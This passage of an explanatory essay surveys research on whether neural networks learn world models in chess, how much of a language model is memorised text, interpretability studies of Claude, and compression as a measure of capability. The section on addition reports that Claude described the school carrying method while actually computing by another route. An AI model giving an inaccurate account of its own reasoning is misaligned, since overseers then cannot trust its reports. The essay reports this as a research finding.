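Researchers usually test chess networks on ordinary games, in which unusual positions are rare. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity built opponents to find a network's mistakes. They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. The collections ranged from 500,000 random games to 16 million human games from Lichess. On new games of the same kind, the networks' moves were legal between 94.65% and 99.98% of the time.

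The strongest opponent checks how much probability the network would give to an illegal reply after each of the opponent's legal moves, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The opponent only makes legal moves, so a network that had fully learned the rules would never fail. The table shows how often a network trained to predict the next move in the Lichess games failed, either by making an illegal move or by wrongly ending the game.

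| How the game began | Failures against random moves | Failures against the strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves from a training game | 10.7% | About 39% |
| 20 random legal moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random legal moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random legal moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

In ordinary test games, 99.85% of this network's moves were legal. It had learned rules that work very well in positions like the ones people reach, but less well the further a game departs from them.

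Some failures don't involve the rules for moving pieces. Against the strongest opponent, a network trained on 10 million random games failed 97.2% of the time, but in about half of its games the error was wrongly predicting that the game was over. Many networks also broke down suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. This shows that they depended on the length of the record, which doesn't affect how pieces move. Networks with the newer design used in Meta's Llama models mostly failed before that point.

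Balogh and Jelasity also compared the networks' moves with the board that linear probes read from them. If a network chose its moves from that board, positions that confused the probe should have led to illegal moves. An opponent that tried to confuse the probe succeeded, but it caused few illegal moves in the networks trained on the large collections of played games. Those networks' illegal moves were usually illegal on the probe's board as well, so the probe had read the board well enough to reveal the mistake. Training networks to report the board along with the next move made the probes almost perfect but hardly reduced the failures.

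This seems to conflict with the experiments in which Li and colleagues, and later Karvonen, changed the board inside a network and its moves changed accordingly. Part of the explanation may be that Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the only remaining step is to turn the activity into probabilities. A board that is still readable there could be left over from earlier layers that used it, whereas the interventions changed the network's activity before it had finished computing a move. Networks may also use the board for most moves and cruder cues for some. Interventions would then succeed on average, but an opponent could still find the exceptions.

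### Illegal moves by general language models

General language models have learned chess from rule books and commentary as well as from game records. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave several of these models written descriptions of positions and asked for the best move in each. They used 500 positions from common openings, 500 reached by 20 random moves, and 500 with pieces scattered at random. The table shows how often the answer was not a legal move.

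| Model | Date of test | Common openings | After 20 random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sept–Oct 2025 | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Sept–Oct 2025 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | Sept–Oct 2025 | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | March 2026 | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | March 2026 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

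The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and end square, and the others are for moves in standard chess notation. Claude's last figure includes 200 answers that hit a length limit, and without them it falls to 54.3%. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the table, so it can't show how often today's best models break the rules.

The rules are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues take the rise in illegal moves as evidence that the models don't apply them reliably in unfamiliar positions, though nobody tested people on the same positions. Much of the rise came from positions where the player to move was in check. These made up 54% of the scattered positions but only 0.4% of the common openings, and most illegal moves failed to deal with the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the scattered positions where it was in check,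 and in only about 1% of the others. The other models' error rates still rose when they weren't in check, though by less.

Reasoning made a large difference, including in the scattered positions, where GPT-5's illegal moves fell from 65% to 12.4%. Nobody is likely to have seen those positions before, so it seems more likely that the model was checking moves against the rules, imperfectly, as it wrote than that it was recalling them. Pleiss and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have memorised, because the relative improvement in move quality per token was smallest in the scattered positions.

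Other benchmarks count illegal moves together with formatting errors. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), failures to follow instructions affected 71.9% of games for models without reasoning and 24.4% for models with it. *ChessArena* (2025) separates the two. In one mode of play, OpenAI's o3 broke the required format in 51.1% of its answers but chose an illegal move in only 1.6%. Giving the reasoning model Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking a list of legal moves reduced its rate of illegal moves from 8.7% to 0.3%.

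Transformers can do better than this in unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on chess alone. It consistently chose valid moves in positions very different from its training data, and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it adapted its strategy to some extent but played worse than programs that search ahead.

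### Why a low loss leaves room for wrong rules

Different internal models can make the same predictions on the available data. An ellipse and a force law give the same future positions for a single planet, so no amount of data about such orbits can reveal which one a network uses. The difference appears only in a new task, such as predicting the force. A network can also plan efficient taxi routes with or without a coherent map, and the difference appears only when it has to handle a detour.

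Two models may differ too rarely for the difference to matter in training, as with the *en passant* rule in chess. A mistake that adds 10 bits to the loss at one position in 10,000 raises the average loss by only 0.001 bits per move. If the surprisal of individual moves typically varies by about 2 bits, the average over a test set of a million moves varies by about 0.002 bits by chance. The mistake would therefore be hard to notice in the loss, and correcting it would improve the loss less than slightly better guesses about common openings would. But an opponent that steers the game towards such positions can cause the mistake in almost every game.

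The training data influence which solution a network finds. Random walks and random Othello games visit many situations that efficient drivers and good players avoid, and networks trained on them recovered more of the underlying structure. Strong players' games also give a network little reason to distinguish an illegal move from a terrible one, because both are almost absent from those games. When Balogh and Jelasity trained networks to spread their probability evenly over all the legal moves, most of them lasted longer against the strongest opponent, but they still failed eventually.

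Architecture also affects what a network learns. The number of bins determined how well a network could learn the planets' positions, and the context length determined whether it learned ellipses or forces. The argument that the best predictor must understand the game is based only on how good the predictions are, so it doesn't account for these factors.

### What remains of the argument

The experiments refute the premise that training reliably finds something close to the shortest procedure that gives the right probabilities. A network can reach a very low loss on ordinary data and still have a broken map, an incomplete grasp of the rules of chess, or no usable notion of force. The experiments are still consistent with the premise that the lowest possible loss requires the right probabilities, because a network that makes an illegal move has not reached the lowest possible loss for that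 position.

These results also don't show that networks never learn a world model. The Othello network trained on random games represents the board, uses that representation to choose moves, and passes the tests that the taxi networks failed. Whether a network has learned the rules is a separate question for each network and kind of data, and accuracy on familiar examples is weak evidence either way.

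A network could predict every planet's position in Vafa and colleagues' simulation without learning anything about force. The planets didn't pull on each other, and the program calculated their paths by solving Kepler's equation, so ellipses were the rule behind the positions. If the planets had noticeably disturbed each other's orbits, fixed ellipses would have given wrong predictions, and learning how the planets attract one another would have been more useful.

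## How much of a language model is stored text, and how much is computation?

Random Othello games hardly ever repeat, so a network trained on them gains little by storing them. But some passages appear on the web thousands of times, and a language model can lower its loss by storing those passages as well as by computing what comes next. Researchers have measured both storage and computation in real language models.

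### What fits into the weights

The weights of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, take up about 140 gigabytes. That is about 0.2% of the size of the text Meta used to train these models, which was roughly 60 terabytes.

Text can be compressed, so the raw ratio exaggerates the shortage of space. Chinchilla reduced Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, the best result in Delétang and colleagues' test. At that rate, the 60 terabytes would shrink to about 5 terabytes, still about 35 times the size of the weights, so the model can't contain all its training text in compressed form.

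The model could still contain any particular book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters and would take up about 22 kilobytes at the same compression rate. The weights would have room for six million novels of that length if every bit could store text.

### Bits per parameter

A network can't use every bit of its weights for storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many it does use. They needed a definition of memorisation that doesn't count everything a model can produce, because a model that gives the right value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it. They compare two code lengths for the same passage, one from the trained model and one from a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

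memorised bits = code length with the reference model − code length with whichever model does better

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 50 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 150 bits of it. If the trained model does no better than the reference, it has memorised none of the passage.

To measure how much a language model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information and no pattern to learn. A model could therefore shorten the encoding of these sequences only by storing information about them. As the number of sequences grew, the total stored by each model rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences.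 Across the models, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels, and Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for facts. All of these are amounts that training achieved, so the true capacity could be higher.

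Nobody has measured the capacity of Llama 3.1 70B this way, and the model is thousands of times larger than those in the experiment with random sequences. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds at this size, it could store about 31 gigabytes, which is less than 1% of the compressed size of its training text. At 0.8 bits per parameter it could store 7 gigabytes, still enough for about 300,000 copies of *The Great Gatsby*.

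### From storing to generalising

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with text from the web, which a model can compress by learning general patterns as well as by storing passages. Models trained on little text memorised it. With more training text, the loss on new text rose just before the training text held more information than the model could store. Beyond that point, models memorised individual passages less and the loss on new text began to fall. This rise and fall is known as double descent.

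One theory, offered by Morris and colleagues, is that a model without room to store every passage has to use the same parameters for many passages. A parameter can serve many passages only if it captures something they have in common.

They also checked how often the models could complete a passage word for word. With enough training text, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. The passages they did complete were predictable, and storing training text made no measurable difference.

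This result depends on Morris and colleagues having removed all duplicate passages from the text. Developers remove many duplicates, but not all. Gan and colleagues review studies in which repetition in the training text was the main cause of memorisation and removing duplicates reduced it. They also describe evidence that near-duplicates contribute to memorisation, since a model can piece a passage together from several overlapping versions. A famous novel is hard to reduce to one copy because it appears on the web in pirated copies, quotations, reviews and school essays.

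A standard way to test whether a model was trained on a passage is to check whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. Morris and colleagues derived a formula for how well this test works and confirmed it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that the test does no better than guessing on the average passage when a model has 100 or more training tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 70B had more than 200, so the average passage in its training data should leave too faint a trace for the test to detect, though some passages leave a much stronger one.

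### Whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books to measure how much of each book they had memorised. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book and George Orwell's *1984* almost completely.

The table shows how much of a book lies in passages that a model would reproduce exactly with at least the given probability. The passages are 50 tokens long, which makes this a demanding test. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% reproduces such a passage only 0.5% of the time. It needs an average of about 98.6% per token to reproduce the passage half the time.

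| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

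*Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over the use of books in training. All three models were trained on a collection that contains both books, so their presence in the training data doesn't explain the difference. Cooper and colleagues suspected that models would memorise popular books more because their text also appears elsewhere, and they chose part of their sample with that in mind. Researchers still don't fully understand why a model memorises some texts and not others.

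Cooper and colleagues tested whether a model could produce such passages just by being good at English, using books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training had ended. No passages came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. From one book of essays, it reproduced only quotations that are common on the web, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

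Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from the whole collection of nearly 200,000 books. That average hides the much higher rate for some books, such as *1984*, so whether the model appears to copy depends on which books are tested.

Commercial models have memorised books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of two in-copyright books from one 2025 commercial model, though most of their trials yielded 10% of a book or less.

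Exact matching also misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports passages that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but a greater than 80% chance of reproducing with a few small differences. Larger models had generally memorised more, as in the other studies.

### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

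In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether a trained model contains copies of works it learned from.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The picture agency Getty Images argued that the model was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. The High Court rejected this argument (Smith, 2025). Its central finding, quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), was that by the end of training the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns. Getty appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

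The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. The regional court found that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and the memorised lyrics inside the model can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal as of January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

*Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the same Munich court ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates music, and ordered it to pay damages. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), the court held that a model contains a copy of a work if the original can be extracted from it, and compared this to lossy formats such as JPEG and MP3.

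The factual findings are easier to reconcile than the legal ones. A model can memorise a few often-repeated songs and retain nothing recognisable of most photographs, so findings about different works in different models can all be right. But the London court treated weights as a record of patterns, while the Munich court looked at the model's output. Both approaches seem to fit the case of *1984* in Llama 3.1 70B, because the patterns in the weights are specific enough to reproduce the book.

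### Common patterns before rare facts

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the two-part description from minimum description length to explain what a model with limited capacity should keep. Suppose storing a fact takes 30 bits of the model's capacity and saves 6 bits each time the fact comes up in the training text. After five mentions, the fact has saved as many bits as it takes to store. If capacity is short, that isn't enough to justify keeping it, because the same 30 bits might save more elsewhere. For example, a rule about word order might save only a hundredth of a bit per sentence, but it applies in billions of sentences.

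Pan and colleagues model text mathematically as the product of two parts, one that generates grammar and one that generates facts. The grammar has a fixed size. The number of facts is unlimited, and their frequencies follow a power law, so a few facts appear often and most appear rarely. An ideal learner of this text uses its capacity first for grammar and then for facts in order of frequency. It stores no facts below a certain frequency, and this threshold is lower for larger models. The models they trained behaved as the theory predicted.

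The theory also explains made-up answers, such as a wrong year for an obscure battle. The model has learned the common pattern, that the answer should be a year and roughly which century fits, but the year itself falls below the threshold.

This supports much of Chiang's comparison with a JPEG, because detail disappears without leaving a visible gap. Near-copies of book passages also fit the comparison.

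A JPEG applies the same rule to every part of a picture, so two equally detailed corners come out equally blurred. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, retained *1984* almost word for word and next to nothing of *Sandman Slim*. This is because what a language model retains depends on how often it appears in the whole training collection, while a JPEG is made from a single picture. More importantly, a language model can be useful for text written after its training, while a JPEG of one picture is no help with another picture taken a year later.

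### Text written after training

If a language model only stored its training text, it would compress new text badly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with text from every month between January 2017 and November 2023. Meta's Llama 2 70B had a training cutoff of September 2022, so it could not have stored articles written in 2023. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original, excluding the size of the model.

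| Text | Llama 2 70B, 2017–2022 | Llama 2 70B, 2023 | gzip, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC front-page news | 6.7% | 7.4% | 37.3% |
| Scientific papers | 8.3% | 8.2% | 33.0% |
| Wikipedia articles | 3.4% | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Program code from GitHub | 3.5% | 3.8% | 16.2% |

When the model compressed news articles published after its training ended, the results were about a fifth of the size that gzip produced. It compressed older articles slightly better, which may be partly because it had stored some of them and partly because it had learned about the people and events in them. This difference is small compared with the model's advantage over gzip. The model compressed new scientific papers no worse than older ones.

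The Wikipedia and code figures are weaker evidence. The test used monthly versions of the same 500 Wikipedia articles, so the 2023 versions contain much text from earlier years. Code files contain a good deal of text copied from other files. News reports also reuse stock phrases and old quotations, but these probably don't account for most of a front-page article.

Gzip is also a weak baseline, since it starts every file with no information about English, while the model has learned from trillions of tokens. The comparison shows that most of what the model learned applies to new text, but not whether the model learned it as grammar and knowledge of the world or as a vast collection of common phrases.

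The ability to compress did not always carry over to images. Llama 2 70B nearly doubled their size when it received them as a series of bytes. Chinchilla had shrunk images in Delétang and colleagues' test, perhaps because the test converted the pixels into ordinary characters, which the model had seen in training. All these models are from 2022 and 2023, and testing a current one requires text written after its training cutoff.

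### How far counting gets

An n-gram table is a vast collection of common phrases, so we can test the claim about co-occurrence by comparing a language model with such tables. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen built a large set of rules from counts of the training text. Each rule is based on up to seven of the preceding tokens. It can keep a token, leave it out, or let any token fill its place. For example, after "the old brown dog gets", one rule might count what followed "dog gets", and another might count what followed "the", then any two words, then "dog gets".

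For each context, Nguyen selected the rule whose prediction was closest to a trained transformer's. That rule's most likely next token matched the transformer's in 79% of cases for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 68% for Wikipedia.

These figures are high for such simple rules, and they show that "it works from word co-occurrence" fairly describes much of a transformer's output. However, Nguyen chose the best rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. A program that had only the rules would have to choose which one to follow in each context, and the study doesn't explain how a transformer does the equivalent. The percentages therefore measure how often at least one counting rule agrees with the transformer, and any fixed procedure for choosing rules would agree with it less often.

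Agreement on the most probable token is also a lenient standard, because much of any text is easy to predict. A table and a brain will both predict the same word after "the United States of", but for different reasons, and they can give it quite different probabilities.

The remaining 32% of tokens on Wikipedia are disproportionately important. Rules based on the previous seven tokens can't use anything from the previous paragraph, but Scheibner and colleagues found that text thousands of characters back still improves predictions. The tokens that depend on such distant context include the result of a calculation, the name of the culprit in a detective story, and a variable that a programmer defined forty lines earlier. A model could agree with the tables nearly everywhere else and still owe most of its usefulness to these tokens. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computation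 to find out how it predicts them.

### Counting characters

The best-studied case is Claude predicting line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a line ends when the next word no longer fits. A language model receives text as tokens of different lengths, and its input doesn't include the number of characters in each token. To predict a break, the model must have learned these lengths. It must then add up the lengths since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

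Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). Alexander's account of a helix-like curve in six dimensions that records the character count is based on this study. He also gives an intuitive reason for the number six on Astral Codex Ten. A separate dimension for each possible count would take about a hundred dimensions for one small task. Recording higher counts as larger values on a single dimension would take only one, but networks can't distinguish values on a line finely enough. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart.

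Some components rotate the curve for the character count relative to the curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the count is a certain distance short of the width. Each component is tuned to a different distance, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the likely next word. If 6 characters are left and that word is "aluminium", which is too long to fit, the model predicts a line break.

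The researchers found that inserting certain pairs of characters, such as "@@", could disrupt the count. These pairs have a special role in some records of program code, and they seem to attract the components that normally locate the start of the line. The mechanism is a calculation, but training fitted it to the texts where it is useful.

### Planning a rhyme

If a model chooses each word only from what usually follows the last few, it can't prepare for a word it will write later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues used rhymes to test whether the same Claude model prepares for later words. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation made of "features", components that respond to recognisable things such as a word or a topic. They could then trace how features influenced each other, and change them to see the effect.

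In one poem, the first line was about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and Claude wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added the features for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that doesn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a word's features made the line end in that word about 70% of the time.

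The intervention changed words in the middle of the line as well as the last one, so the planned word influenced the words leading up to it. Shai and colleagues' theory of prediction would lead one to expect this, since information about later tokens can help to predict the next. The result is strong evidence against the idea that a system trained to predict the next word can't look beyond it. In the 30% of cases where the added word didn't appear, there may have been other influences, or features that the method missed.

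### Adding two numbers

Arithmetic is a simple test of whether a model has learned a general method, because its procedures are short and exact. Researchers have studied the internal computations of several models during addition and have described their findings in different ways.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. The other finds its last digit, using features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and that favour answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit features also became active in texts that contain no sum, such as a list of references where the model had to predict a journal volume's year from its number, which requires the same addition.

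When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. That explanation resembles those in its training text, but Claude actually got the answer by a method that hardly anyone writes down. In this case, its explanation is closer to stored text than its calculation is.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a more uniform method in three medium-sized open models. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on several circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 7 and 17 are in the same place. To add two numbers, the models in effect add their angles on these circles, like turning the hand of a clock. When the researchers replaced a model's internal activity for a number with the matching point on a fitted helix,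 the replacement had nearly the same effect on the answer as the original activity.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) comes to a different conclusion. In the open models it covers, each neuron that mattered for arithmetic responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range, and raised the probability of answers that fit the pattern. Correct answers came from many such neurons acting together. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, neither a general algorithm nor memorised sums. Lin and colleagues used the same phrase for the local rules in the Othello network.

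These accounts may conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 could implement a heuristic, and it could also represent one position on a circle with a period of 10. Such neurons amount to a method if together they cover all the cases consistently. The studies mostly used numbers of up to three digits, so they provide little evidence about how a model adds two twenty-digit numbers. A current model would normally write out the steps or run a program to do that.

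All of them also involve storage. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" work like an entry in an addition table, which children memorize too. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so a small table and a rule for using it can handle any number of sums. Such a system both stores the table and computes the sums, few of which need to have appeared in its training text.

### How complete the accounts are

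Line breaks, rhymes and short sums are a tiny part of what a language model does, and researchers chose them partly because they looked feasible to study. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they said, it captured only a small part of the mechanism, because its readable approximation of the network leaves some of the network's activity unexplained.

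The gap has not closed since. Jack Lindsey announced in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks, because this had proved difficult. The team is putting more effort into safety work that can produce results within 18 months, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey writes that these tools are useful but not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

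Nobody can say what percentage of a language model is stored text and what percentage is computation, because the weights hold both, often in the same parameters, and researchers have traced only a few computations from input to output. But they can answer the question for a particular book or skill. The answer is mostly storage for the first *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B, and mostly computation for the end of a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

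## Are the models that compress best also the most capable?

A model lowers its loss by storing passages, learning grammar and facts, and computing what comes next. Most of this also helps it answer questions and write programs, so the models that compress text best should also be the most capable. Researchers proposed using compression to measure artificial intelligence long before chatbots existed.

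### A test and a prize

In 1950 Alan Turing described an imitation game, in which a machine wins if a judge who exchanges written messages with it takes it for a person. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, suggested testing machines on text compression instead. Answering "What are roses?" takes much the same knowledge as predicting the next word after "Roses are", and the size of a compressed file doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Mahoney also argued that perfect compression is harder than winning the game, because a perfect compressor needs the right probability for every answer, while a machine can win by always giving the most likely one.

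The best of the seven programs Mahoney tested compressed *Alice in Wonderland*, reduced to letters and spaces, to 1.86 bits per character. Shannon's upper bound for English was 1.3. Mahoney then scrambled a novel by swapping letters within words, whole words, or whole phrases. Compression generally worsened more for the better programs, so they had made more use of the order of words and phrases.

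In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter started the Hutter Prize, which pays for better compression. Entrants now have to shrink a billion bytes of Wikipedia, and an entry that beats the record by 2% wins 2% of €500,000. The size of the program is added to the size of the compressed file. The rules ban graphics processors and outside data, and limit each program to 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours on a test laptop. Hutter explains in the prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, that if the program's size didn't count, an entrant could hide the text in the program or submit a gigantic network trained on the whole internet.

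The record listed in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* is 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix and won €7,950. A newer entry, *cmix-obias*, builds on their work and includes a small component trained in advance, whose weights take up 23,002 bytes.

Mahoney runs a separate ranking for the same file, without the prize's hardware limits. The table's figures come from Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, except for one from Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026). All include the size of the decompression program. The figure for fx2-cmix is slightly lower than the prize's because the prize also counts the compressor.

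| Program | How it predicts | Total size in megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | Pointers to repeated text and common symbols | 322.6 |
| fx2-cmix | A mixture of many predictors | 110.4 |
| nncp | A transformer that learns as it compresses | 107.3 |
| tufazip | A transformer with a head start, which also learns as it compresses | 105.4 |

For *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, Downing (2026) trained two transformer layers in advance and compressed them to 4.33 megabytes. The program copies them into twelve layers, with 163 million parameters in all, and keeps training them as it works through the file. This is prequential coding that starts from pretrained layers, so the program never has to send the final parameters. The process takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors. Downing adds that a dozen programs that combine a neural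 network with other methods can beat it.

A good score on the Hutter Prize's one-gigabyte file is weak evidence of general ability. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asks whether the programs learn syntax, semantics or just formatting, and suspects that recent ones fit this file too closely. The rules allow a program to fail on every other file. Hutter replies that major progress will come from programs that learn the regularities from the text itself, and that these will compress other text well too. He may be right, but the prize still measures how much a compact program can learn from one gigabyte. Large language models are far too big to enter, although they have learned far more that is useful for answering questions.

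### Bits per character and test scores

To compare large models, researchers leave out the parameters and use text that the models are unlikely to have stored. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, did this with 31 public models from many organisations. They took "intelligence" to mean the average score on 12 standard tests in three areas, and chose recent text to match each area:

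| Area | Text to compress | Examples of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | Trivia and exam questions |
| Programming | 98 million characters of code, mainly Python | Writing short functions |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | School and competition problems |

They measured loss in bits per character because models split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token can't be compared. They also gave every model the same context length, 1,900 tokens.

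The average score rose almost in a straight line as the bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect falling line, so bits per character accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores. A typical model was about 3 percentage points off the line. Within each area, the correlation was around −0.95. This result was stronger than earlier ones, which had mostly compared versions of a single model, because these models differed in size, design and training data.

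Huang and colleagues call the relation a universal principle, but it weakened considerably when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages, or general knowledge with the compression of code. They also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation. Those models scored higher than their compression predicted and gave unusually high probabilities to the test problems, a sign that the problems were in their training data. Excluding them was reasonable, but removing models that don't fit also makes a correlation look stronger. The study covered only well-trained base models, tested on short inputs.

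A correlation also doesn't show that better compression produces higher scores, since companies that spend more on training tend to get both. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment that provides some evidence that loss matters apart from spending. Models trained on the same data had the same abilities whenever they had the same loss, even if they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* also cites a finding that as few as 39% of individual tasks improve predictably as models grow, so an average can hide a lot of irregularity.

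### Newer models

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models on text published in July 2026. Models that compressed the text better again tended to score higher on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and the link was strongest for technical text. But which model compressed best depended on the text. The table shows the compressed size as a share of the original, excluding the size of the model.

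| Model | English fiction | Mathematics papers | C++ code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.17% | 5.98% | 3.16% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 9.73% | 5.78% | 3.33% |
| RWKV7 13.3B | 9.30% | 6.13% | 3.59% |

Of the three models, Qwen compresses mathematics papers best and fiction worst. RWKV7 compresses fiction better than Qwen with less than half as many parameters. Because the ranking of compressors changes with the type of text, no single ranking exists that could match a single ranking of capability.

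The linear relationship between compression and capability fails most clearly in programming. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation. This was partly because of the tests, since base models often fail to answer in the required format. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on one benchmark, but only one after brief training on 4,995 examples meant to teach the format and no new knowledge.

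With this correction and a wider range of tasks, the relation reappeared, but now the logarithm of the score followed a straight line, with a correlation of −0.956. Equal savings in bits therefore multiplied the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well the two curves fitted, so the exact shape needs testing on other models. The empty answers matter more than the exact shape, because two models can have the same knowledge of programming and one can still score far lower if it doesn't put its answers in the expected form.

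### Measuring a whole system in bits

Many language models now run programs, search the web and check their own work, so their loss on plain text captures only part of what people use. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) propose measuring the whole system by counting the bits a sender must supply for the system at the receiving end to reconstruct a target, such as a chess move or a text. The count excludes the task description, the model and the tools, because both ends already have them.

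The value of a tool is then the average number of bits it saves:

value of a tool = code length without the tool − code length with it

In chess, for example, a list of the legal moves saves bits, as it does in Lichess's format.

Some tasks have many acceptable results. A protein, for example, may only have to pass certain checks, not match a given protein exactly. In such cases the sender tries random seeds one at a time until the system produces an acceptable result, then sends the number of that seed. With 1,024 seeds to choose from, this takes 10 bits, plus 1 bit to indicate which kind of code follows. If no seed works, the sender uses arithmetic coding instead.

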